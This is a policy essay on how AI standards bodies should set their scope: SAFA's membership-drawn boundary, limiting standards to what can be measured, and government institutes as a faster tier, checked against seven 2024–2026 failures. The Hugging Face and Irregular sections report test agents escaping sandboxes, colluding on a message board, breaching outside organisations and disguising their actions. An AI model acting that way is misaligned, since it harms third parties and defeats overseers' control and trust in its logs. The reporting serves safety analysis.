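Even for direct harm, the argument depends on how fast abilities spread. Suppose a frontier model becomes able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and cheap models can do the same 12 months later. Testing the frontier model provides a very useful year of warning. But if the body raises its thresholds during that year, the cheap models will be exempt when they gain the ability. A frontier-only body could avoid this by keeping a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability, separate from its general ranking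 of models. It would then have to accept that some small developers' models will eventually cross one of these thresholds.

### Members who draw their own boundary

The main objection to SAFA is that the companies it covers would set its scope. They could choose a scope that suits them, and it isn't always obvious which scope that would be.

Suppose the three founders' best models score 91, 89 and 88 on SAFA's benchmarks, and an open-weight rival scores 85. A threshold of 87 would exclude the rival. While review is voluntary, that could hurt the rival, because cautious customers may prefer a model that has passed. Hassabis expects the Frontier Lab label to carry "significant prestige". If review later becomes compulsory, a threshold of 80 would include the rival and make it pay for audits that the founders can more easily afford. The founders could therefore gain from a high threshold at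 first and a low one later. They could also protect their own products with a threshold of 87 if, for example, one founder has a cheaper model that scores 86, which would be exempt even with ten times as many users as that founder's best model.

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Amodei asked in September for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that frontier laboratories could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", or making it harder for competitors to enter the market.

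Hassabis suggested that the body be able to coordinate a slowdown among Frontier Labs if necessary, which carries a larger legal risk. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that US courts could treat an agreement to slow development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements.

FINRA depends on its members for money, and its record offers some evidence of how such a body uses its power to designate firms. In the first year that it could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, according to an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting that Kahn cites. SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises firms involved in securities litigation, so it isn't a neutral judge, and a regulator might reasonably start slowly with a new power. Still, FINRA's choice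 of which firms to label is much closer to SAFA's problem than the usual complaint that its fines are too low.

Hassabis anticipated some of these criticisms. The board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, who could object to a self-serving threshold, but he doesn't propose how many seats they should have. If they held four of twelve seats, for example, the other members could outvote them. He also wants the body to eventually develop its own held-out tests, which developers can't see in advance and so can't train their models to pass. At first, though, the body would design its tests in consultation with the Frontier Labs, so the companies would have the most influence when it set the first threshold.

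Defenders can also point out, correctly, that few people outside the laboratories know enough about frontier models to set a sensible threshold. This makes complete independence hard to achieve. 李's list of possible scientific advisers for SAFA, some of whom had not yet been approached, includes Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It also includes Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but Christiano's board seat would be an obvious conflict of interest if SAFA had to decide whether an OpenAI model was in scope.

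The strongest safeguard in Hassabis's original plan was federal oversight, which SAFA, as reported, lacks. A brokerage firm's customers can at least complain to the SEC about FINRA. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must approve any private organisation that assesses frontier models and must keep the power to act when private assessment fails. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, made a simpler request, reported by Kahn, for independent audits and a clear path from voluntary to compulsory rules.

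Companies also tend to leave the boundary vague in their own proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a plan that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's framework. OpenAI described how federal law should override state law in far more detail than how to define thresholds, measure models or set up the institutions that would assess them, which would leave much of that work to policymakers.

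Having a legislature or agency set the boundary, as Anthropic proposes, would remove most of the conflict, and SAFA would write the tests. If no government is willing to do that, SAFA could publish its thresholds before its members run the benchmarks, and then publish the scores of every model that narrowly misses. Meta or a startup could then check whether its exclusion followed from the scores.

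## The case for covering only what can be measured and agreed

Published scores help outsiders only if they trust the test, and testers haven't agreed on how to measure many of the abilities that make frontier models dangerous. Some specialists therefore want a standards body to ask first whether anyone knows enough about a subject to write a good standard for it. Only subjects that pass would then be judged on interoperability, shared infrastructure or systemic impact. The IETF's competence limit in RFC 3935 is a mild version of this idea.

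A standards body could easily agree on how to measure a model that turns scanned letters into text. A laboratory can have clerks type out 1,000 letters, count the words the model gets wrong, and expect another laboratory to get nearly the same result. A test of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen is much harder to agree on, because testers have to decide who counts as a novice, which steps people can safely attempt, and how much better than an internet search the model must be.

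A body that writes a standard too early can do damage. If the standard's test misses the danger, regulators and customers may trust a model because it passed, and developers will have spent money preparing for the wrong thing.

### Fifty interviews about fairness in language models

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence for limiting standards to what can be measured and agreed. It draws on interviews with 50 experts, including AI standards writers at traditional bodies, people at rival organisations such as industry consortia, and users of standards in government and business. Interviews cannot show how well a standard works, but they are useful here because there is little public data on who drafts or adopts AI standards.

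The study focused on fairness and bias in large language models. Fairness is complex, but researchers had studied it for years before these models appeared. If standards bodies struggle with it, they will probably find newer problems even harder.

The interviewees thought international standards could help. They credited the traditional bodies with a strong reputation, robust procedures, broad international membership and a record of influential standards. But they described four problems.

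Companies have little incentive to adopt AI standards. Some have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, but interviewees considered them exceptions. Industry consortia and government institutes also publish guidance that overlaps with formal standards, and some people found the number of options overwhelming. Certification could encourage adoption, but a certificate for a language model may lose its value soon after the developer updates the model.

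Fairness also involves disagreements that technical experts cannot settle. Under a US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. If an employer interviews 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 70%, which is a warning sign. One interviewee said that deploying a standard based on this rule in the UK would be illegal under the country's equality laws.

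The third problem was unequal participation. One interviewee contrasted well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Some large technology companies place experts on several national committees and so influence several countries' votes. But other leading developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent, so the committees lacked some of the people who knew the newest models best.

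The procedures were slow for such a complex technology. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Including more people sometimes caused further delay, because newcomers reopened questions the group had nearly settled. Another difficulty is that much of the work on bias deals with programs that sort people or things into categories. A program that selects job applicants has a success rate for each group, but a chatbot that writes stories, references and legal advice has no single rate to compare across groups.

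### Standards for the trailing edge, specifications for the leading edge

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should work on well-established "trailing-edge" issues and write general standards for processes and management, rather than try to "standardise the frontier". They argue that consortia and government institutes should handle "leading-edge" technical issues and supply detailed specifications to support the formal standards.

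For example, a formal standard could require a developer to test for bias before release, record the results and decide what to do about them. A benchmark from MLCommons could supply the questions and the scoring method. Once models got nearly every question right, MLCommons could replace the benchmark without any change to the standard.

Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. Newer organisations could replace the traditional bodies, as the IETF largely did for internet standards. But companies have less reason to write strict AI standards without outside pressure, because most AI standards limit harm to other people instead of making products connect. Traditional bodies could also use their fast-track procedures more. Roberts and Ziosi thought these were still too slow, and that lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to capture the process.

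The division of labour is sensible, but the case study doesn't show how far it should apply to dangerous models. Roberts and Ziosi say that fairness does not represent every area of advanced AI. People in different countries disagree about what a fair outcome is, while almost everyone agrees that a model should not help someone make a pathogen. Committees might agree on the aim of a pathogen test more easily than of a fairness test, but they would still disagree about how much risk to accept and would have to work around secret evidence.

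### Company safety frameworks and general risk standards

Formal standards bodies know a good deal about managing risk, even if they know little about frontier models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares general risk-management standards, such as ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. A safety framework is a company's own policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

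| | Company frameworks | Risk-management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | Mostly a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | A method for finding risks, with no fixed list |
| Setting limits | Dangerous abilities, usually described in words | Likelihood and severity of harm, often with numbers in high-risk industries |
| Analysis | Mainly model tests, sometimes with early signs that trigger deeper ones | Several techniques, few of them designed for frontier AI |
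| Safeguards | Specific measures, such as misuse filters and staged release | General steps, with a duty to justify them and check that they work |

Mature standards can be precise. In aviation, the industry limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. AI companies' frameworks usually describe a catastrophe to avoid, but rarely include an explanation of how a test result changes its likelihood, or whether a threshold for biological risk represents the same level of danger as one for cyberattacks.

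The general standards have their own weaknesses. They were designed before general-purpose models became common, and ISO reviews them every five years. They also rarely include some useful features of the company frameworks, such as testing by outsiders. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards with the company frameworks.

OpenAI's 2025 framework already uses measurability to limit its scope. It covers a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or irreversible. A severe risk could therefore fall outside the framework simply because nobody had worked out how to measure it. Meta's conditions are similar but don't require the risk to be measurable.

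A formal standard could avoid this without inventing a measure by requiring developers to list the severe risks they can't yet measure, explain how they set their thresholds, and say who may stop a release. Committees know how to write such requirements, which is presumably why the INCITS 594 project began with a risk-management framework. So even a strict limit based on maturity leaves room for some standards on the most dangerous models.

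### Certifying processes before models

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, also recommend starting with processes. Tabassi used to be NIST's chief AI adviser, and Nguyen held a similar post at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency. In response to Hassabis's plan for a frontier standards body, they argue that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Benchmarks become too easy, evaluators don't report the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate goes out of date when the system changes.

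A reassuring test result can still be very uncertain. If a model fails all 50 attempts to break into a test system, and the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. A report that gave only the score, "0 out of 50", would omit this uncertainty.

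Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring before certifying a particular model on a particular date. They think a standards body should state that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence, and that its charter should require it to revise its methods regularly. Although the science is weak, they don't treat that as a reason to wait, and they call the open questions "design requirements". They also want evaluators to have access to models that companies use only internally, which would include the unreleased model that can exploit flaws in power station software.

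A company can follow a good certified process and still build a dangerous model. An assessor can confirm that the company tests its models every week, but the certificate provides little assurance if those tests can't detect the danger. Process standards can be introduced sooner than model tests, but they will eventually need good tests to refer to.

### The riskiest systems are often the least mature

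Critics can object that a limit based on maturity postpones work on the systems that need it most. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the newest models, and testers have had the least time to compare methods for those models. If a model gained such an ability in January 2027 and testers needed a year to agree on a method, an ISO standard that took another 18 to 36 months would arrive between July 2029 and January 2031. If cheap models gained the same ability within a year of the first model, they would have had it for at least 18 months when the standard arrived.

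This reply is most convincing when a capable model could cause harm directly. When a failure would spread because many others depend on the system, a committee can usually measure what it needs, such as how quickly customers could switch. A body that covered only mature subjects could write good standards for the letter-reading model and for the fraud model that a country's banks share, but it would keep postponing the pathogen test, however severe the risk.

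The best answer for those who would limit scope is to divide the work by time as well as by organisation. A faster body writes a provisional specification, which testers use and correct, and a traditional body later turns the parts that worked into a formal standard. Industry consortia could write the specifications, but Nguyen and colleagues want no AI company money to influence them, so government AI safety institutes are an obvious candidate.

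### Government institutes as the faster tier

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, proposed that the institutes contribute to international standards because they combine technical expertise with government backing. It compared three groups of countries on speed of response, perceived legitimacy and expertise. The brief rated a group of like-minded countries, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU's members, high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. It rated the worldwide membership of SC 42, ISO and IEC's AI committee, high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise. A third group, built around the US and China, could work on matters that need mutual trust, such as plans for responding to incidents.

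The ratings suggest starting with the like-minded group, and the brief proposed that the group could submit its standards to SC 42 later. But it acknowledged that most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff, since few had the job of setting standards.

The institutes have since produced guidance that shows how the faster tier works in practice. Their international network has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. It met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of preliminary agreements and open questions in February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The full guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July, seven months after the meeting, which is fast compared with ISO.

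The network achieved this speed with a narrow scope. The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which a program, often another language model, grades a model's answers. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, choose existing tests that fit, and draw out the model's full ability before recording a score. It leaves out:

- tests of agents that use tools and carry out long tasks
- attempts to break through a model's safeguards
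- assessments that need specialist knowledge
- tests of how a model tends to behave
- studies of how much a model helps people perform a task
- the interpretation of results

These exclusions rule out most of what evaluators would need for the two hardest examples. Evaluators would have to let a model use tools in a realistic copy of a power station's systems to find out whether it could attack the station. They would have to compare people with and without the model to find out whether it helps a novice make a pathogen. The faster tier therefore began with one of the more mature subjects, much as a traditional body might have done.

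NAAIMES had a reasonable explanation for leaving subjects out. Its guidance is mainly for independent evaluators, including new ones, who will probably run automated tests first, and it refers them to other publications for several of the omitted subjects. NAAIMES also warns that automation can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score. The same could happen to a standards body that chose its subjects by how easily it could measure them. The network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next work, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

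Individual institutes test dangerous models before there are agreed methods for doing so. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Some were of unreleased models, and developers often reduced or removed safeguards so that testers could see what the models were capable of. This experience is what a provisional specification needs, if the institutes can share enough of it.

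The second step, from a provisional draft to a formal standard, is slow and has its own requirement for how mature a topic must be. In March 2025, NIST announced Zero Drafts, a pilot project to prepare thorough drafts that standards bodies could develop further. NIST says the project takes topics with "a science-backed body of work". The first public draft, on how to document datasets and models, appeared 16 months later, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) explains that NIST will revise it before submitting it to a standards body. If NIST submitted it in January 2027 and the standard then took 18 to 36 months, it would be ready between July 2028 and January 2030.

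Governments can also stop the process. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. If a provisional specification stays secret, outsiders can't correct its method, and it is unlikely to become a good formal standard. CAISI also had only about $15 million for the year, while its British counterpart had almost six times as much.

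Secrecy is a particular problem when testing models for cyberattack abilities. US Executive Order 14409 set up classified tests to decide which models have advanced cyber abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. The government has good reason to hide the details of an attack, but it could publish the test conditions and the uncertainty in the results.

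The two-tier answer works only if the faster body chooses its subjects by risk. If both bodies wait for a subject to mature, the faster one just adds to the volume of documents that the interviewees found overwhelming. A better rule would be to choose subjects by the scope criterion and the type of document by the subject's maturity.

For the pathogen test, a traditional body could begin with a process standard on who may run the test, how they record its conditions and who sees the results. The institutes could meanwhile publish a provisional method that expires after 12 months, and share any dangerous details only with approved testers. The expiry date would make it harder for regulators to treat a first attempt as permanent. If several laboratories got similar results with the method, and specialists agreed that it measured real help, a formal standard could follow. Otherwise the institutes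 would have to revise the method or acknowledge that they had no working method.

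## How AI failures have spread, and which criterion would have caught them

A standards committee that chooses its subjects by risk needs to know whether serious failures reach people through interfaces between systems, through dependence on shared infrastructure, or directly from what a capable model can do.

Seven cases from 2024 to 2026 provide some evidence. The sample is small and was limited to large or well-documented cases, so it can't show how common each kind of failure is. The first two cases did not involve AI, but AI companies and their customers depend on the same kinds of components.

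### Three failures of shared components

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The computers crashed and kept restarting, which disrupted hospitals and airlines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the faulty version was live for 78 minutes. Many customers recovered within hours, but CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its sensors (the programs on customers' machines) were online again on 29 July, ten days after the update.

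Withdrawing the update prevented new crashes but didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. A contract with a rival security company wouldn't have helped, because nobody could install the rival's product on a computer that wouldn't start. As with a flawed open-weight model, the time to repair each copy mattered more than the time to find another supplier. Market share would also have been a poor warning, since a share under 1% is below the Basel Committee's cut-off for banks.

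Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a long outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. InfoQ (2025) traces it to a hidden defect in the automated system that managed internet addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database service. Other software could no longer find the database. Several AWS services relied on DynamoDB, including the one that starts new servers, so the failure could reach customers who did not use it directly.

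AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the first period of database errors from 11:48 pm to 2:40 am Pacific time, just under three hours. Customers' problems didn't end until 2:20 pm, more than eleven hours later. A standard that measured only how fast AWS restored the database would have missed most of the outage.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. Prince (2025), its chief executive, explained in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor to a site is a person or an automated program. A file that feeds the model doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that reads it, which then stopped working. Many people couldn't reach ChatGPT and other services. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

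Cloudflare's bot-detection model may have been good at spotting bots. Neither an accuracy test nor a test for dangerous capabilities would have found the fault. Cloudflare wasn't on the EU's DORA list, published the same day as the failure. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the list is limited to finance, but a standards body that used the same list would have overlooked the company.

### AI services that failed in 2026

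ChatGPT and other OpenAI services had errors for almost seven hours on 23 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) attributed them to failed network maintenance at an unnamed infrastructure provider. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic then caused a second disruption.

Two days later, OpenAI's services failed again, in two periods totaling 85 minutes. OpenAI (2026) blamed an incompatible update to an internal service that, among other things, checked users' identities. This outage looked much like the earlier one to customers, but only the earlier one came from another company's network.

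On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. OpenAI reported a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI also apologised to "impacted compute partners". eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Grok was down the longest, for three hours and 37 minutes. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

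The overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok may have been a coincidence rather than the result of a hidden shared component. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers had identified no common cause. The likelihood of a coincidence depends heavily on how often each service fails. If each had problems in 1% of hours, independently of the others, all three would overlap for about one hour in 114 years. At 5%, they would overlap for about one hour a year. The monitoring service Pulsetic counted more than 100 ChatGPT incidents between mid-August and mid-November, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?*. If each had lasted an hour, ChatGPT would have had problems almost 5% of the time. Many of those incidents were minor, though, so three major outages would overlap by chance for much less than an hour a year.

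The coding tool Cursor blamed its own problems that day on the failures of both Grok and Claude, although using models from several developers should make it more resilient. Having several suppliers gives a product little protection if it needs more than one of them at once, or if they fail together.

ChatGPT has had further trouble since then. The latest case reported in UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026) was on 25 November, when OpenAI found the problem but didn't immediately explain its cause.

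### Different models that make the same mistake

A model that stays online can still give wrong answers to everyone who uses it. In an "algorithmic monoculture", many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) found that this can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm never breaks down and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

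The argument concerns employers who hire from the same pool, and an invented example shows how it works. Two firms choose one after the other, in random order, from three applicants, two good and one bad. A ranking algorithm puts the bad applicant first 10% of the time, second 40% and last 50%. Each firm's own interviewers do slightly worse, putting the bad applicant first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%, but the two firms' interviewers make mistakes independently.

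If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its first and second choices. The bad applicant therefore gets a job

10% + 40% = 50% of the time.

If both rely on interviewers, the first firm hires the bad applicant 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, one good applicant is left, and the second firm's interviewers wrongly prefer the bad one with a probability of 20% plus half of 30%, or 35%. The total is

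0.20 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 48%.

The less accurate method gives a slightly better result because the second firm gets a fresh opinion. But neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm makes a bad hire 25% of the time with the algorithm and 25.75% of the time with interviewers. If its rival uses interviewers, the algorithm's advantage is larger. Shared suppliers create the same problem.

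Buying from different developers may help less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two leaderboards and a task screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree one-third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to have more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

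Some of this agreement may come from the test questions. If the answer key is wrong, the best models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. If an option is cleverly misleading, most of them will choose it. The study still gives good reason to doubt that a second model provides an independent check.

Suppose a bank uses a second model to check the first one's decisions, and each model errs in 10% of cases. If each decision has four options and the errors are independent and random, both models would choose the same wrong option in about 0.3% of cases, and the check would miss those errors. If both models instead erred together in 5% of cases and chose the same wrong option in 60% of those, the check would miss errors in 3% of all cases, nine times as many.

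The shared-infrastructure criterion could cover this risk, but only if the committee counted similar models as a shared dependence. DORA's registers and the Basel data identify common suppliers but don't show whether models make the same mistakes. An evaluation standard could fill this gap by requiring laboratories to publish models' answers to each question, so that anyone could calculate how often their errors coincide. None of the seven cases tests this, because correlated mistakes rarely produce an event with a date and may instead lead hundreds of employers to reject the same applicants.

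### The breach of Hugging Face

Errors can also pass from one agent to another. Huang, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put faulty agents into small teams that worked on tasks such as programming and translation. Performance fell least when one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other, and fell more in a chain where each agent passed its work to the next. Letting agents challenge the messages they received, or adding an agent to inspect them, recovered much of the loss. Performance can therefore depend on how agents are connected as well as on how good each one is, at least in small teams whose designers chose the connections.

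In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around these controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

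Two staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Once it was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined, although agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their task.

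At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI (2026) later updated its first disclosure to add that the agents had reached four accounts on four other online services. It found no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruders had altered its public models or datasets, and confirmed that the software the company publishes was clean. This is probably the most important fact for judging how far the harm spread, because many developers download models from Hugging Face, and one altered model could have reached companies that had no part in OpenAI's test.

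The model's capability started this failure, but communication between agents made it larger. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results might help other agents. An evaluation standard that tested one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what hundreds of copies can do together.

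The design of the test also contributed. Its 898 tasks included 198 (about 22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. An evaluation standard could require testers to remove impossible tasks or to give agents an acceptable way to stop. Testers could do either without knowing in advance which model is dangerous.

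OpenAI had earlier warnings. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant these signs were. They restarted the tests after fixing some of the faults. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about the agents on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first signs. No outside committee could have acted on those signs, because they were private.

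The independent investigation took only six days and mostly covered the week from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, and the investigators stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A more unusual problem is that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had disguised some of what they were doing, though only on a small scale. A standard format for agents' logs would have been little use if the agents could change what went into them.

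Hugging Face had a different dependence problem when it investigated the attack. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing material from the attack. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A substitute existed, but a company without the hardware or expertise to run one might have waited much longer for results.

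### One contractor and four AI companies

In a separate set of incidents, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations during tests run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' cyber abilities for several leading developers.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to one test scenario, which used a company name that Irregular's engineers thought was fictional but that matched a real internet domain. The test environment also had internet access, left on by mistake. In a few runs, models attacked the real organisation as if it were part of the exercise. Irregular has no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems, and it fixed the problem before the first public disclosure.

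Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was that first disclosure, on 30 July. The company's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as finding six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, the earliest from April. At that rate, a laboratory running 1,000 tests would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any such run.

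Meta's case became public in early August. Willison quotes a Meta spokesperson who attributed it to Irregular's "misconfiguration". Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had drawn attention to a startup that all three trusted. Google's case became public in September. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reported that Google had confirmed its model entered three companies' systems in May.

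This was largely one failure that affected four developers, rather than four separate failures. Irregular is a real example of a testing contractor that has few customers but matters because of who they are.

Irregular thinks the incidents reveal little about any particular model, because the target was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken in. This is partly right, but capability was still necessary for the failure, since a weaker model would have done no damage with the same internet connection. The models may also have behaved differently. In ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google says Gemini stopped before doing further damage, while the article reports that Claude continued after recognising that the companies were real.

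An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Irregular's mistaken setting played no part, suggests that fixing the contractor's error would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### The seven cases against the criteria

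The table gives one verdict for the system that failed and another for the interface most closely involved. "Yes" means a committee could have put that system or interface in scope using information available before the failure. It doesn't mean the committee would have found the fault or that a standard would have prevented it. The table uses the broad definition of systemic impact, not a frontier-only one.

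| Case | What failed or carried the failure | Interoperability | Shared infrastructure | Systemic impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | System: security software | No: one company made and updated it | Yes: hospitals and airlines relied on it and couldn't repair it quickly | Yes: simultaneous crashes could foreseeably disrupt care and travel |
| | Interface: its link with Windows | Yes: it joined two companies' products | Yes: every affected computer used it | Yes: a fault there could stop the computer |
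| AWS, 2025 | System: database service | No: the faulty part was internal | Yes: many firms relied on that AWS region | Yes: a long failure could stop many services |
| | Interface: internet address lookup | Yes: the IETF already had a standard | Yes: almost every online service needs it | Yes: services that can't be found can't work |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | System: bot detector | No: Cloudflare built it for its own network | Yes: as part of a network that many sites used | Doubtful: a bot detector looks harmless |
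| | Interface: file that fed the detector | No: Cloudflare made both ends | Doubtful: outsiders had no reason to notice it | No: nothing suggested that it could do serious harm |
| OpenAI outage, 23 July 2026 | System: provider's network | No: maintenance was internal | Yes: if the committee had records of suppliers' suppliers | Doubtful: most users could manage without ChatGPT for a few hours |
| | Interface: link between provider and OpenAI | Yes: two companies exchanged traffic | Yes: on the same condition | Doubtful: for the same reason |
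| Outages of 3 September 2026 | System: hosted AI models | No: each company ran its own | Yes: many businesses used them, and checking a replacement takes time | Yes: but mainly because of what the models can do |
| | Interface: the models' APIs | Yes: customers' software connected to them | Yes: customers reached the models through them | Doubtful: losing the connection for hours seemed tolerable |
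| Hugging Face, 2026 | System: OpenAI's internal model | No: it wasn't a product | No: no customers depended on it | Yes: comparable models could already carry out long cyberattacks |
| | Interface: boundary between the test and the internet | No: its purpose was to prevent a connection | No: only OpenAI relied on it | Yes: if the remit included internal tests |
| Irregular's tests, 2026 | System: test environment | Yes: if the remit included comparable test results | Yes: by its customers' importance, but not by their number | Yes: it ran capable models without their usual safeguards |
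| | Interface: link between models and environment | Yes: different companies built the two sides | Yes: several leading developers used it | Yes: it determined what the models could reach |

The interoperability criterion covers five of the seven interfaces but only one of the failing systems, and that one only when the criterion is extended. Even where it covers the interface, a standard might not have helped. Internet address lookup has followed an IETF standard for decades, and the standard worked as intended in October 2025. The fault was in AWS's own software for managing the addresses.

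The link between Irregular's environment and its customers' models is a more promising subject for a standard. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers, and a shared specification could require this. If such a specification had included a field for internet access, and someone had checked it, one mistaken setting might not have affected four developers.

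The shared-infrastructure criterion covers six of the seven failing systems and misses only OpenAI's internal model. But most of the sample consists of outages, which people write reports about because many customers notice them. If the sample had included five cases of model misuse instead of five outages, the criterion could easily have missed most of the systems.

The criterion also tends to identify the right company but not the fault. A committee could have known in 2024 that many hospitals used CrowdStrike's software, but not that a particular update would crash their computers. Knowing the company may be enough for a deployment standard. For example, a rule that suppliers send updates to a few computers first limits the damage even from faults nobody has thought of. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead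 of 8.5 million.

The systemic-impact criterion covers five of the seven systems, including the model that the shared-infrastructure criterion misses. This result partly reflects hindsight, since almost anything seems capable of serious harm once it has caused some. A committee that listed every product whose failure could disrupt a hospital in 2023 would have had thousands of entries, including CrowdStrike's software. The table doesn't count the harmless systems that each criterion would also have covered, and this broad version of systemic impact would probably have covered the most.

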